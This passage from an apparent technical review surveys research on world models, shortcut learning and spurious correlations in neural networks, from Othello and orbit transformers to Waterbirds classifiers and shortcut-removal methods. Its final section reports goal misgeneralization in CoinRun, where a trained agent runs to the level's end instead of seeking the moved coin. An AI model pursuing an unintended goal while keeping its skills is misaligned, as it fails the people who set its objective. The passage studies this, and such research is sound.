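In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 20 million games written as lists of moves. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. On the inductive bias probe, it scored 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them. A transformer trained on the same tasks from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves barely changed the first score but made the model treat more different boards as the same.

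The researchers suspected that the models were grouping boards by the moves they allow. They fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board from a list of moves, and found that incorrect reconstructions often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. They then calculated the distinguishing score separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, where the transformer scored 0.46, and for pairs with different legal moves, where it scored 0.63. All five kinds of network scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, both in Othello and in the corridor, where positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves.

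These scores show a tendency to merge rather than a complete merger, which would have brought the lower score to zero. Some of the gap may also arise because two boards that allow the same moves probably have more discs in common than two that do not, and a sensible learner would expect similar boards to have similar labels. The random labels don't reflect this expectation, because they are assigned as if every way of grouping boards were equally likely, much as Watanabe's theorem treats groupings of swans and ducklings.

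Learning to predict moves helped on more regular tasks. After further training to judge which colour had more discs on the board, the transformer that had learned from games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. It had therefore learned a good deal about the board, but did not base all its generalizations on the board. Networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe also tended to do better on such tasks.

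### Why next-token training rewards the merger

The corridor is the simplest example of this incentive. At positions 2, 3 and 4, the three possible tokens are equally likely, so the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/3. The usual training error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that comes next, which here is ln 3, or about 1.10. A model that makes this prediction has the same error whether it merges the three positions or keeps them apart, so predicting the next token alone does not train it to distinguish them.

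The difference matters one step later, because a move to the left puts an agent at position 2 against the wall but not an agent at position 4. A network with a fixed memory has to store the position to get this right, but a transformer can recount from the full list of moves. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) that this ability removes the pressure to keep a compact summary of the past. Their argument fits the corridor results, where the transformer did worse than networks that update a running memory.

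A transformer represents some discs that do not affect the next move, which would be unexpected if immediate predictions were the only influence on what it learns. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why by dividing the training signal for a feature at a given point in the sequence into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next token. The second, pre-caching, comes from later predictions that use the activity at this point. The third, circuit sharing, arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every point, so a feature it learns where it is useful also appears where it is not.

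Rofin and colleagues measured how much each part contributed as an Othello transformer learned to represent the board's squares. The direct part helped with squares that affected the next legal moves. For the other squares, the direct part's contribution was indistinguishable from zero, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both helped. Ordinary probes could therefore read the irrelevant squares better than chance, though less accurately than the relevant ones. The researchers confirmed the bias that Vafa's team found and showed that training also counteracts it.

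Teoh and colleagues propose a safeguard called next-latent prediction. Alongside the transformer, they train a small second network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that if both this prediction and the ordinary next-token prediction are perfect, the internal state must contain everything about the past that helps predict the future. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. The state is enough to predict the next token, and the state and that token are enough to predict the next state, which is enough to predict the token after that, and so on.

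In the corridor, such a model could no longer merge positions 2 and 4, because a move to the left leads to a different state from each. The guarantee does not prevent splitting, because an internal state that stored the entire list of moves would also satisfy the theorem, even if it represented RRL and RP as unrelated. In practice, the researchers found that their method produced more compact representations than ordinary training and improved performance on planning and reasoning tasks.

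### The reply: from unordered bins to forces

The failure with orbits had another cause. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that dividing space into bins and giving each bin its own token discards the order of the bins. Before training, bin 3,500 is no closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, because each token starts with its own random list of numbers. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours, and it cannot compute a force that depends on distance unless it learns the layout of the bins well.

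Using the trained model that Vafa's team had released, the researchers tried to recover each token's true coordinate from a weighted sum of the numbers representing it. The best weighted sum reached an R² of about 0.86 in each direction. The model preserved rough positions but lost the fine detail. When the researchers plotted the tokens along a circular orbit, the points formed four fuzzy clusters instead of a circle.

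To find out what makes a good map, they trained small transformers on simple oscillations in one dimension. With V bins and D training tokens, the map's error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. At the scale of the original experiment, adding data brought diminishing returns, while reducing the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. However, the number of bins can only be reduced so far, because bins that are too wide make the predictions coarse.

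Continuous coordinates avoid the problem because they represent nearby positions as nearby numbers. Vafa's team had tried them and found that they worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues found that the cause was accumulated error. The model predicts a long orbit by using each prediction as the starting point for the next, so small errors grow, and without bins nothing limits them. The simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

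They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target. This taught the model to recover from small errors like its own. With a moderate amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than tokens for every amount of training data they tried. Without noise, the best token models could do better when data was plentiful, as it was in the original study.

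Better predictions still did not produce Newton's law. For that, the researchers had to limit how far back the transformer could look. In Newton's physics, a planet's acceleration depends on where it is now. If r₀ is the previous position, r₁ the present one and Δt a short time step, the next position is approximately

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ − (Δt)² GM r₁ / |r₁|³,

where M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Two positions are therefore enough, provided that GM is known.

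The researchers trained transformers with different context lengths, meaning the number of past positions given as input, and used linear probes to look for two sets of features. The first set was the strength and direction of the force, and the second described the whole ellipse, including its length, width and orientation.

| Positions the model can see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Errors in long predictions |
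|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | larger |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | smaller |

The transformer represented the force almost perfectly with a context of two points, but with 100 points it represented the ellipse instead and predicted the orbit better. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower sensitivity to noise, because an error in any one point changes a curve fitted to many points less than it changes a step calculated from the last two.

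This is good evidence that context length affects what a transformer represents, but it only partly answers the original challenge. GM is always 1 in the new simulations, whereas Vafa's team varied the star's mass tenfold. When the mass is unknown, two positions are not enough, because it takes a third to show how sharply the orbit bends. The probes also show only that the force can be decoded from the network's activations, not whether the network would use it in a new task, which the inductive bias probe tests.

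### Whether the Keplerian model is an error

Newtonian and Keplerian features group the same moments differently. Suppose two comets pass through the same point on different orbits around the same sun. A Newtonian model groups them together at that moment because the sun accelerates them equally, while a Keplerian model separates them because their ellipses differ. The groupings are reversed for a single comet near the sun and far from it, since its ellipse is the same but the forces on it are very different.

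Neither grouping is spurious in this setting. A lone planet under the sun's gravity follows an ellipse, which can be calculated from the planet's position and velocity if the sun's mass is known. The same calculation can be reversed to get the position and velocity from the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel. The representations therefore contain much the same information, but make different things easy to read off. Goodman's point about luggage applies here too, because the ellipse is more useful for predicting next year's position and the force for calculating the effect of a rocket engine.

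The Keplerian model would fail if, for example, a second star passed close by, because the planet would leave its ellipse and the model can only continue ellipses. A Newtonian model could add the second star's pull to that of the first. Neither team's training data contained such a case, so the data did not favour Newton's law. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian model to do better in radically new situations, but they call this speculation.

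Their work also shows a trade-off in discovering laws of nature by training networks to predict. The restriction that produced the Newtonian features made long predictions worse, so an engineer choosing the model with the lowest error would have chosen the Keplerian one. The people who chose the restriction also already knew how many past positions Newton's law requires.

### Agents that succeed without accurate predictions

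Unlike a model that only predicts orbits, an agent has to predict the effects of its own actions. Many modern agents do this with a learned latent world model. An encoder turns observations into an internal state, z, and a dynamics model predicts the next internal state from the current one and the agent's action. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tests whether agents that succeed at a task have learned such a model correctly.

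They call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Predicting the next internal state after an action must give the same result as taking that action in reality and encoding what happens, and different states of the world must have different internal states. Without the second condition, a model that encoded every observation as the same internal state would pass, because it would always predict the next one correctly.

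For the first condition they define a measure called latent rollout consistency, or LRC. The dynamics model starts from an encoded observation and runs blind for H steps, using the agent's actual actions but no new observations. Write ẑ_H for the internal state it predicts and z_H for the one the encoder produces from what really happened. Then

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H),

calculated over many episodes, so that 100% means perfect prediction and 0% is no better than always guessing the average. The measure gives more weight to parts of the internal state that vary more, so it could overlook errors in a feature that is important but weakly represented, like the hard feature in the small networks described earlier. As a check, the researchers also translated the predictions into physical positions and velocities. The two measures agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

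They tested three kinds of agent (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on three simple simulated machines. In one, CartPole, the agent moves a cart back and forth to swing a pole upright and balance it. Some agents received the true positions and velocities, and others received only camera pictures. With pictures, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 still earned high rewards, but their predictions soon went wrong. TD-MPC2's consistency on CartPole after ten steps was 97% with the true values and 30% with pictures.

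A model can also predict well but earn little reward. LeWM, which learns to predict without any reward and plans afterwards, reached 97% after ten steps of prediction from pictures but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received the true values. Swinging the pole up takes many more than ten steps, so good short predictions were not enough. In another test, a single TD-MPC2 model learned 30 tasks from true values, and its reward on a task was not significantly correlated with the accuracy of its predictions there.

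To find out how TD-MPC2 succeeded with poor predictions, the researchers removed the parts trained to estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the dynamics model alone. Agents with accurate predictions did as well as before. The agents that used pictures did much worse on CartPole and a similar pendulum task, because the parts trained on reward had been compensating for the inaccurate dynamics model.

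Some of the difficulty came from missing velocities, since a single picture does not show how fast anything is moving. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities raised its ten-step consistency from 30% to 81% but hardly changed its reward. The form of the input also mattered. When the researchers scrambled the true values with a reversible formula, which loses no information, LeWM could solve CartPole after one layer of scrambling but not after two.

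According to the paper's abstract, none of the models solved a task by modelling its dynamics faithfully. That is a little too strong, because LeWM solved CartPole from the true values with a consistency of 99.9% after 30 steps. Elsewhere, the authors more modestly call their results counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model.

### What a general agent must have learned

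A theorem seems to point the other way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They use "world model" for an estimate of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. Their agent receives goals made of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

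|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner crosses a door sill in 30% of its attempts. We give it a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left first and then cross the sill at most k times in ten attempts, or turn right first and then cross it more than k times. A good agent picks the more likely option. For k = 2, it turns right, because the probability of more than two successes is 62%. For k = 3, it turns left, because the probability of at most three is 65%. We can infer from this switch that its success rate is around 30%, even if no part of the robot calculates that number.

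Longer goals make the estimate more precise. For a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51. But the error can exceed the probability itself when an event is rare. If the probability is 0.001, the same formula allows an error of about 0.006, so the agent could have learned almost nothing about the event. A second theorem shows that an agent that is good only at immediate outcomes need not have learned the probabilities at all.

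In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered an accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. The theorem itself covers only agents that do not act at random, in environments that have a finite number of states and that the agent can observe fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can observe only in part, although the randomness makes the estimate less accurate.

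The theorem is compatible with the failures above. The orbit transformer does not pursue goals, and an agent trained only to balance a pole is not general in the sense the theorem requires. More importantly, the theorem is about information that someone could extract from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that it does not show how the agent uses this information, or whether the agent plans with it. The agent's dynamics model could be inaccurate while the parts that choose its actions contain the information it needs. This would fit what happened when Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed those parts from TD-MPC2.

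*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows how the range of an agent's goals affects which states the agent can merge. The paper studies agents that learn values, which are estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. In the earlier example of a corridor with five positions, suppose an agent's only goal is to reach the middle. Positions 2 and 4 have the same value because both are one step away, so the agent cannot tell from the values alone which of them an action leads to. If the agent also learns to reach position 1, the values differ, because position 2 is one step from that goal and position 4 is three.

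The researchers developed a method for inferring the model of the environment that an agent's values imply. They prove that with enough varied goals only one model fits, and that it is accurate if the values are. In environments with a finite number of states and random outcomes, singling out one model can require at least as many goals as there are states, but a few were often enough in practice. With four goals, they extracted an accurate model from an agent that controlled Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm also used in the LRC study.

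Those four goals concerned only the arm's position. Yet when the researchers trained a new controller entirely inside the extracted model, it could bring the arm in the original simulation to chosen speeds almost as well as possible. The original agent's values contained enough information about speed for a task the agent had never been trained to do.

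## Bird classifiers that rely on the background

It was debatable whether the orbit transformer's ellipses counted as a mistake, because they were a real regularity in its data. Waterbirds, the standard test of shortcuts in image recognition, avoids this doubt because the researchers planted the spurious feature themselves. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds in a forest.

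*ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same dataset, gives the sizes of the four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that labels every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird would get 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. It would get the other 240 wrong, scoring 0% on both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Because the average hides this, researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure.

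Real networks also learn something about the birds. Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a common image network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on Waterbirds. It averaged 97.3% on new images but scored only 60.0% on its worst group. (They weight the average by the group sizes in training, so it mostly reflects the matching backgrounds.)

### Why the shortcut wins

A rule based on the bird would classify every training image correctly, but a large network can do the same by relying on the background and memorizing the 240 exceptions, which make up the last 5% of the images. The network above classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. By then the training error is close to zero, so there is almost nothing left to push the network towards a rule based on the bird. Memorizing those 56 birds is little help in classifying a new one.

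Simplicity bias, the preference for simple rules mentioned earlier, also plays a part. It can lead networks to ignore complicated features that predict the answer equally well or better. Shah and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case in 2020 with pictures made of two halves, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) repeated the experiment in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a car or a truck. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks followed the digit and scored 0% on pictures where the halves disagreed.

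LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, have proved that this must happen in one simple setting. Each example is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The right answer is

y = −x₁x₂,

which is the XOR function from the small networks described earlier, with +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0. The third number, x₃, is the shortcut. It equals y in most examples and −y in a small share λ of them, so unlike x₁ or x₂ it gives a clue on its own. The rest is noise.

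The network has one hidden layer, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both its layers at once on fresh batches of examples. The theorem assumes small starting weights, large batches and a hidden layer that is neither too narrow nor too wide. Its most restrictive assumption is that λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so the exceptions become vanishingly rare as the lists get longer. Then, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for a large constant C, the trained network satisfies

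accuracy where the shortcut holds ≥ 1 − d^(−C)

accuracy where the shortcut fails ≤ d^(−C).

For long lists, these are practically 100% and 0%. By the time the network reaches this state, it has trained for enough steps to have learned XOR if x₃ had been pure noise.

The proof follows the weights of each hidden unit. Write s for the strength of its response to the shortcut, r for the strength of its response to XOR, η for the learning rate and θ for the size of the starting weights. Once the signs of the weights have lined up, which happens very quickly, each early step changes the two strengths by roughly

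change in s ≈ η(s + θ)

change in r ≤ about η(r + θ/√d), ignoring powers of log d.

Both strengths grow exponentially at similar rates. But the shortcut's strength also increases by a steady amount, because x₃ predicts the answer on its own. The corresponding increase for XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d, or about 100 with 10,000 inputs.

Later, the shortcut slows the learning of XOR. An example affects the weights less as the network becomes more confident of the right answer. Once the network can confidently classify the majority using x₃, those examples almost stop affecting the weights, even though it could have learned XOR from them too. The exceptions still have a strong effect, but they are too rare to stop the shortcut from growing.

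That last step fails if the exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, like the 5% in Waterbirds, so the theorem does not cover that case. In simulations with 100 inputs, networks did learn XOR when λ was large enough. Some hidden units then responded to XOR while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealized single unit, in which the response to XOR grows at the rate

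R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

This gives about 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the rarer exceptions make learning about three times slower. Nobody has yet proved a corresponding result for a whole network.

### Training on the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so it can neglect a group that makes up 1% of the data. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the error of the worst group instead. If L_g is the average loss on group g, the aim is to find the weights that minimize

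max over g of L_g.

The version by Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a priority, q_g, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a training example and calculate its loss, ℓ. If the example belongs to group g, multiply q_g by exp(cℓ), where c is a small constant.
2. Rescale the priorities so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to q_g.

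Groups with large errors therefore gain priority. An earlier version switched entirely to the worst group each time, but its training was less stable.

Memorization can make this method fail too. If the network fits every training image, all the losses are near zero and there is no worst group to prioritize. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group when the networks trained for as long as usual. Group DRO worked well once the researchers prevented memorization, either by stopping early or by adding a strong penalty on large weights. With the penalty, it scored 84.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds. Ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3%, because the network could no longer fit every image and errors on the rare group add the least to the average loss.

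Small groups are also easier to overfit, so the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With further tuning, worst-group accuracy reached 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

The main drawback is that somebody has to suspect the background in advance and label it in every training image. The labels don't have to be perfect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for the person's sex with one for wearing lipstick, and added labels for four irrelevant attributes such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the right labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

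### Reweighting the mistakes

A simpler approach is to show the network every group equally often. This gave 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature in MultiNLI is the presence of negative words such as "never".

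*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to reweight without labelling the groups in the training data. They train one network briefly and collect the training images it gets wrong. They then train a second network on all the images, repeating those it got wrong many times. The first network has not had time to memorize the exceptions, so its mistakes should include most of them.

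On Waterbirds, the mistakes included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and the second network scored 86.7% on the worst group. But the reported percentages imply that about half of the roughly 260 mistakes were waterbirds on water, where the background shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that these were hard because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images. Leaving them out lowered the worst-group score to 80.7%. The method thus corrected imbalances in both the backgrounds and the numbers of birds.

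The method still needs some group labels. The researchers used a separate set of labelled images, the validation set, to choose settings such as how long to train the first network. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%. With only a tenth of the labelled validation set, 119 images, worst-group accuracy was still 86.9%.

### Looking for what stays the same

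Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses data from several environments, such as photographs from different places. Suppose that 95% of waterbirds are on water in one collection and 70% in another. The best way to use the background then differs between the collections, but the best way to use the bird's shape is the same in both. The method trains a model to use features for which the same final classifier works best in every environment. In practice, it adds a penalty when a small adjustment to that classifier would reduce the error in any one environment.

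The method can fail in two ways. If both collections had 95% of their waterbirds on water, the background would be as stable a cue as the bird, so the method would not reject it. If the network memorizes all its training images, no adjustment can reduce the error further, so the penalty disappears whatever features the network uses.

Delzer and Bender (2026) report in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that independent benchmarks have sometimes found that ordinary training matches or beats the leading methods for removing shortcuts. They are referring to these methods in general, not invariant risk minimization in particular.

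### Retraining only the last layer

The methods above assume that a network has to be trained differently from the start. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks had already learned about the birds by training them on Waterbirds and then testing them on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey background |
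|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched birds could classify birds well once the background was removed, so its failures were not due to an inability to recognize birds.

The researchers also found that a network's output for a picture is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose positive scores mean "waterbird", and a waterbird contributes +2 and a land background −3. The total for a waterbird on land is −1, so the network calls it a landbird. If we doubled the weight on the bird and halved the weight on the background, the total would be 4 − 1.5 = +2.5, and the network would classify the bird correctly without having to learn anything new about birds.

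Their method, deep feature reweighting, makes this kind of change. They train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer, and run the rest on a small set of images in which all four groups are equally common. They then train a new last layer on the resulting activity, using logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights on unhelpful units toward zero. To use more images, they repeat this with ten different balanced samples and average the weights.

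| Method | Images that need background labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9% | 94.2% |

The repair that needed the least computation therefore did at least as well as the others. Kirichenko and colleagues also describe a 2022 follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues, who found that the features from ordinary training were about as good as those from specialized methods such as group DRO. In these benchmarks, the networks usually represented the right feature but did not give it enough weight.

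The Waterbirds networks had already been trained on ImageNet, where they could have learned about birds without the planted backgrounds. The networks for the two-part pictures started from random weights, and the researchers still got similar results. When the halves agreed in 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could identify the harder half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. The exception was the combination of digits with cars and trucks when the halves always agreed, where the network did not represent the vehicle well enough for a new last layer to identify it.

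A network can also lose useful information before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining a classifier on features from all the layers. Last-layer retraining also corrects some preferences only partly. ImageNet networks tend to judge objects by texture when texture and shape conflict, and the ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues started from followed shape in 21.4% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

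Getting enough balanced images is a more practical problem. The Waterbirds validation set has plenty of mismatched birds, but a real project's might not. Delzer and Bender tested several methods with only 1,000 images, and the smallest group had 8 images for training and 2 for validation. A balanced set drawn from that training data has 8 images per group, which may not be representative, and two validation images are too few to choose settings reliably.

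In their comparison, the most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which creates the missing examples. An image generator edits each picture just enough to change the classifier's prediction. A person, or a reliable model in their place, then judges whether the true class has changed. If only the background has changed, the method adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. This can work even when the rare groups have no training examples, a case that group DRO and last-layer retraining cannot handle.

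### Shortcuts that nobody has labelled

All these methods need someone to recognize the shortcut, either by labelling groups or by judging edited pictures. A shortcut nobody suspects is harder to find, especially if the data contain no exceptions. For example, if a game's coin is always at the end of the level during training, the agent makes no mistakes that would reveal whether it is following the coin or heading for the end of the level.

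In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) look for such shortcuts in a classifier's weights instead of its mistakes. Their method, BEE, uses models such as CLIP that turn pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture of a forest and the word "forest" get similar lists. The researchers add a single layer with one list of weights for each class. Each list starts as the model's numbers for the class's name, such as "landbird", and training on the dataset then changes it.

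To find out what the weights have moved towards, the researchers caption the training images automatically, extract key phrases, and use a language model to remove those that refer to the classes themselves. Each remaining concept, c, gets a score for each class, k:

score(k, c) = w_k · c − min over all classes j of w_j · c.

Here w_k is the class's list of weights, and the dot product measures how well those weights match the concept. A high score means the concept favours this class over at least one other, although it is not part of the definition of either class. The highest-scoring concepts included "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" for landbirds, and "lake", "boat" and "lifeguard" for waterbirds.

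On ImageNet, the method linked firemen to the class "fire truck". The researchers generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked them by hand. The CLIP-based classifier recognized every peafowl in the first set but only 5.3% in the second, where it labeled 93.4% of the pictures "fire truck". The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 also fell, from 100% to 30.1%, so the shortcut probably came from ImageNet, where firemen often appear beside their trucks, and not from CLIP.

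Shortcuts are easier to find than to remove. When all the mismatched birds were deleted from the Waterbirds training set, a penalty that kept the weights of both classes equally similar to each suspicious concept raised worst-group accuracy from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 38.9% for group DRO. With random concepts unrelated to the classes, accuracy reached only 46.6%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right concepts. But on CelebA, the penalty raised accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%. BEE can find only concepts that appear in the captions, so it would miss a shortcut that is hard to name.

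Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, search for shortcuts in text and then test whether a model really uses them. In MultiNLI, the odds that a pair of sentences is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high if the word "never" is present, but a model trained on the data might not rely on the word. Their procedure has four stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
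2. The program runs each line on the training data and keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of it.
3. A language model edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the meaning, and a second one checks the edit. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops significantly, the pattern counts as one the classifier uses.
4. The confirmed patterns divide the data into groups for last-layer retraining, so nobody has to label them.

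The test confirmed that the language model BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in MultiNLI, but it confirmed only six for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data. RoBERTa did not rely on the patterns associated with contradiction. On film reviews, the method found patterns that predicted the label, but the classifier used none of them, and retraining on them did not help.

For online comments, where mentions of some social groups correlate with the label "toxic", retraining with the automatic groups matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with hand-labelled groups. However, when an example contains several patterns, the language model normally removes them together, so the editing test can attribute one pattern's effect to another.

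### Newer models

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are trained on vast and varied data, so one planted background is no longer a suitable test. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from 11,225 mistakes that GPT-4o made on existing tests. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out those that seemed to come from a spurious feature. For example, a model might judge that someone is skiing because they are carrying ski poles. For each of the 194 remaining cases, the researchers generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three leading models by 30 percentage points or more.

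All 15 models tested did worse on the 124 original pictures than random guessing, which would score 40.7%. The best reached 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. Part of this gap is due to how the pictures were selected, because GPT-4o had got every original picture wrong and other models may share its weaknesses. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test, and the best model on them, o4-mini, scored 51.5%. The benchmark therefore shows that many models made these errors, but not how often the errors occur in normal use. The newest models in the study, o3 and o4-mini, are well behind those of late 2026.

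Warning the models about misleading features helped. GPT-4o's score on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9% when the prompt asked it to describe any such features before answering, but only to 25.0% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Fine-tuning worked better. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated pictures for some of the patterns and tested it on original pictures for others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so it had learned something about misleading features in general. But its overall performance fell by 14%, perhaps because many of the associations it had learned to rely on less are usually right.

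Recent language models also learn planted shortcuts. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned two small models to judge whether a text was positive or negative. When capitalization predicted the answer in 99% of the training examples, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on text without the shortcut was 49.0%, about what random guessing would achieve, compared with 93.2% after training on unbiased data. Gemma 3 1B's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 60.2%.

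Singh also trained two linear probes at every layer, one for the right answer and one for the shortcut. Each probe defines a direction in the model's activity. If u and v are the two directions, their overlap is

|u · v| / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. In the deeper layers, more overlap went with a larger loss of accuracy on text without the shortcut. Adding the overlap to the training objective as a penalty made the models much more robust to the capitalization shortcut, and to one based on how many words two sentences share.

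The penalty barely helped with a third shortcut, a speaker's name or label at the start of the text, because the directions of the two features were already almost at right angles. Even when two features are separated inside a model, its later layers can still use the wrong one.

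## A game agent that ran to the end of the level instead of seeking the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video-game agent by rewarding it for collecting a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, with no exceptions like the 240 pictures in the Waterbirds training set that show a bird against the wrong background. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. They first called this a failure of objective robustness. In the 2022 version of their paper, they adopted the term now in general use, goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

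### The experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun, to test how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. A program generates each level. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps. The agent receives a reward only for collecting the coin.

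Agents learn such games by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and the training program adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that led to reward more likely. The agent in this experiment saw only the picture on the screen. Its network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

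Each test level was new and had its coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately. If the agent died or got stuck, it lacked the skill. If it reached the end without the coin, it had the skill but was following the wrong goal.

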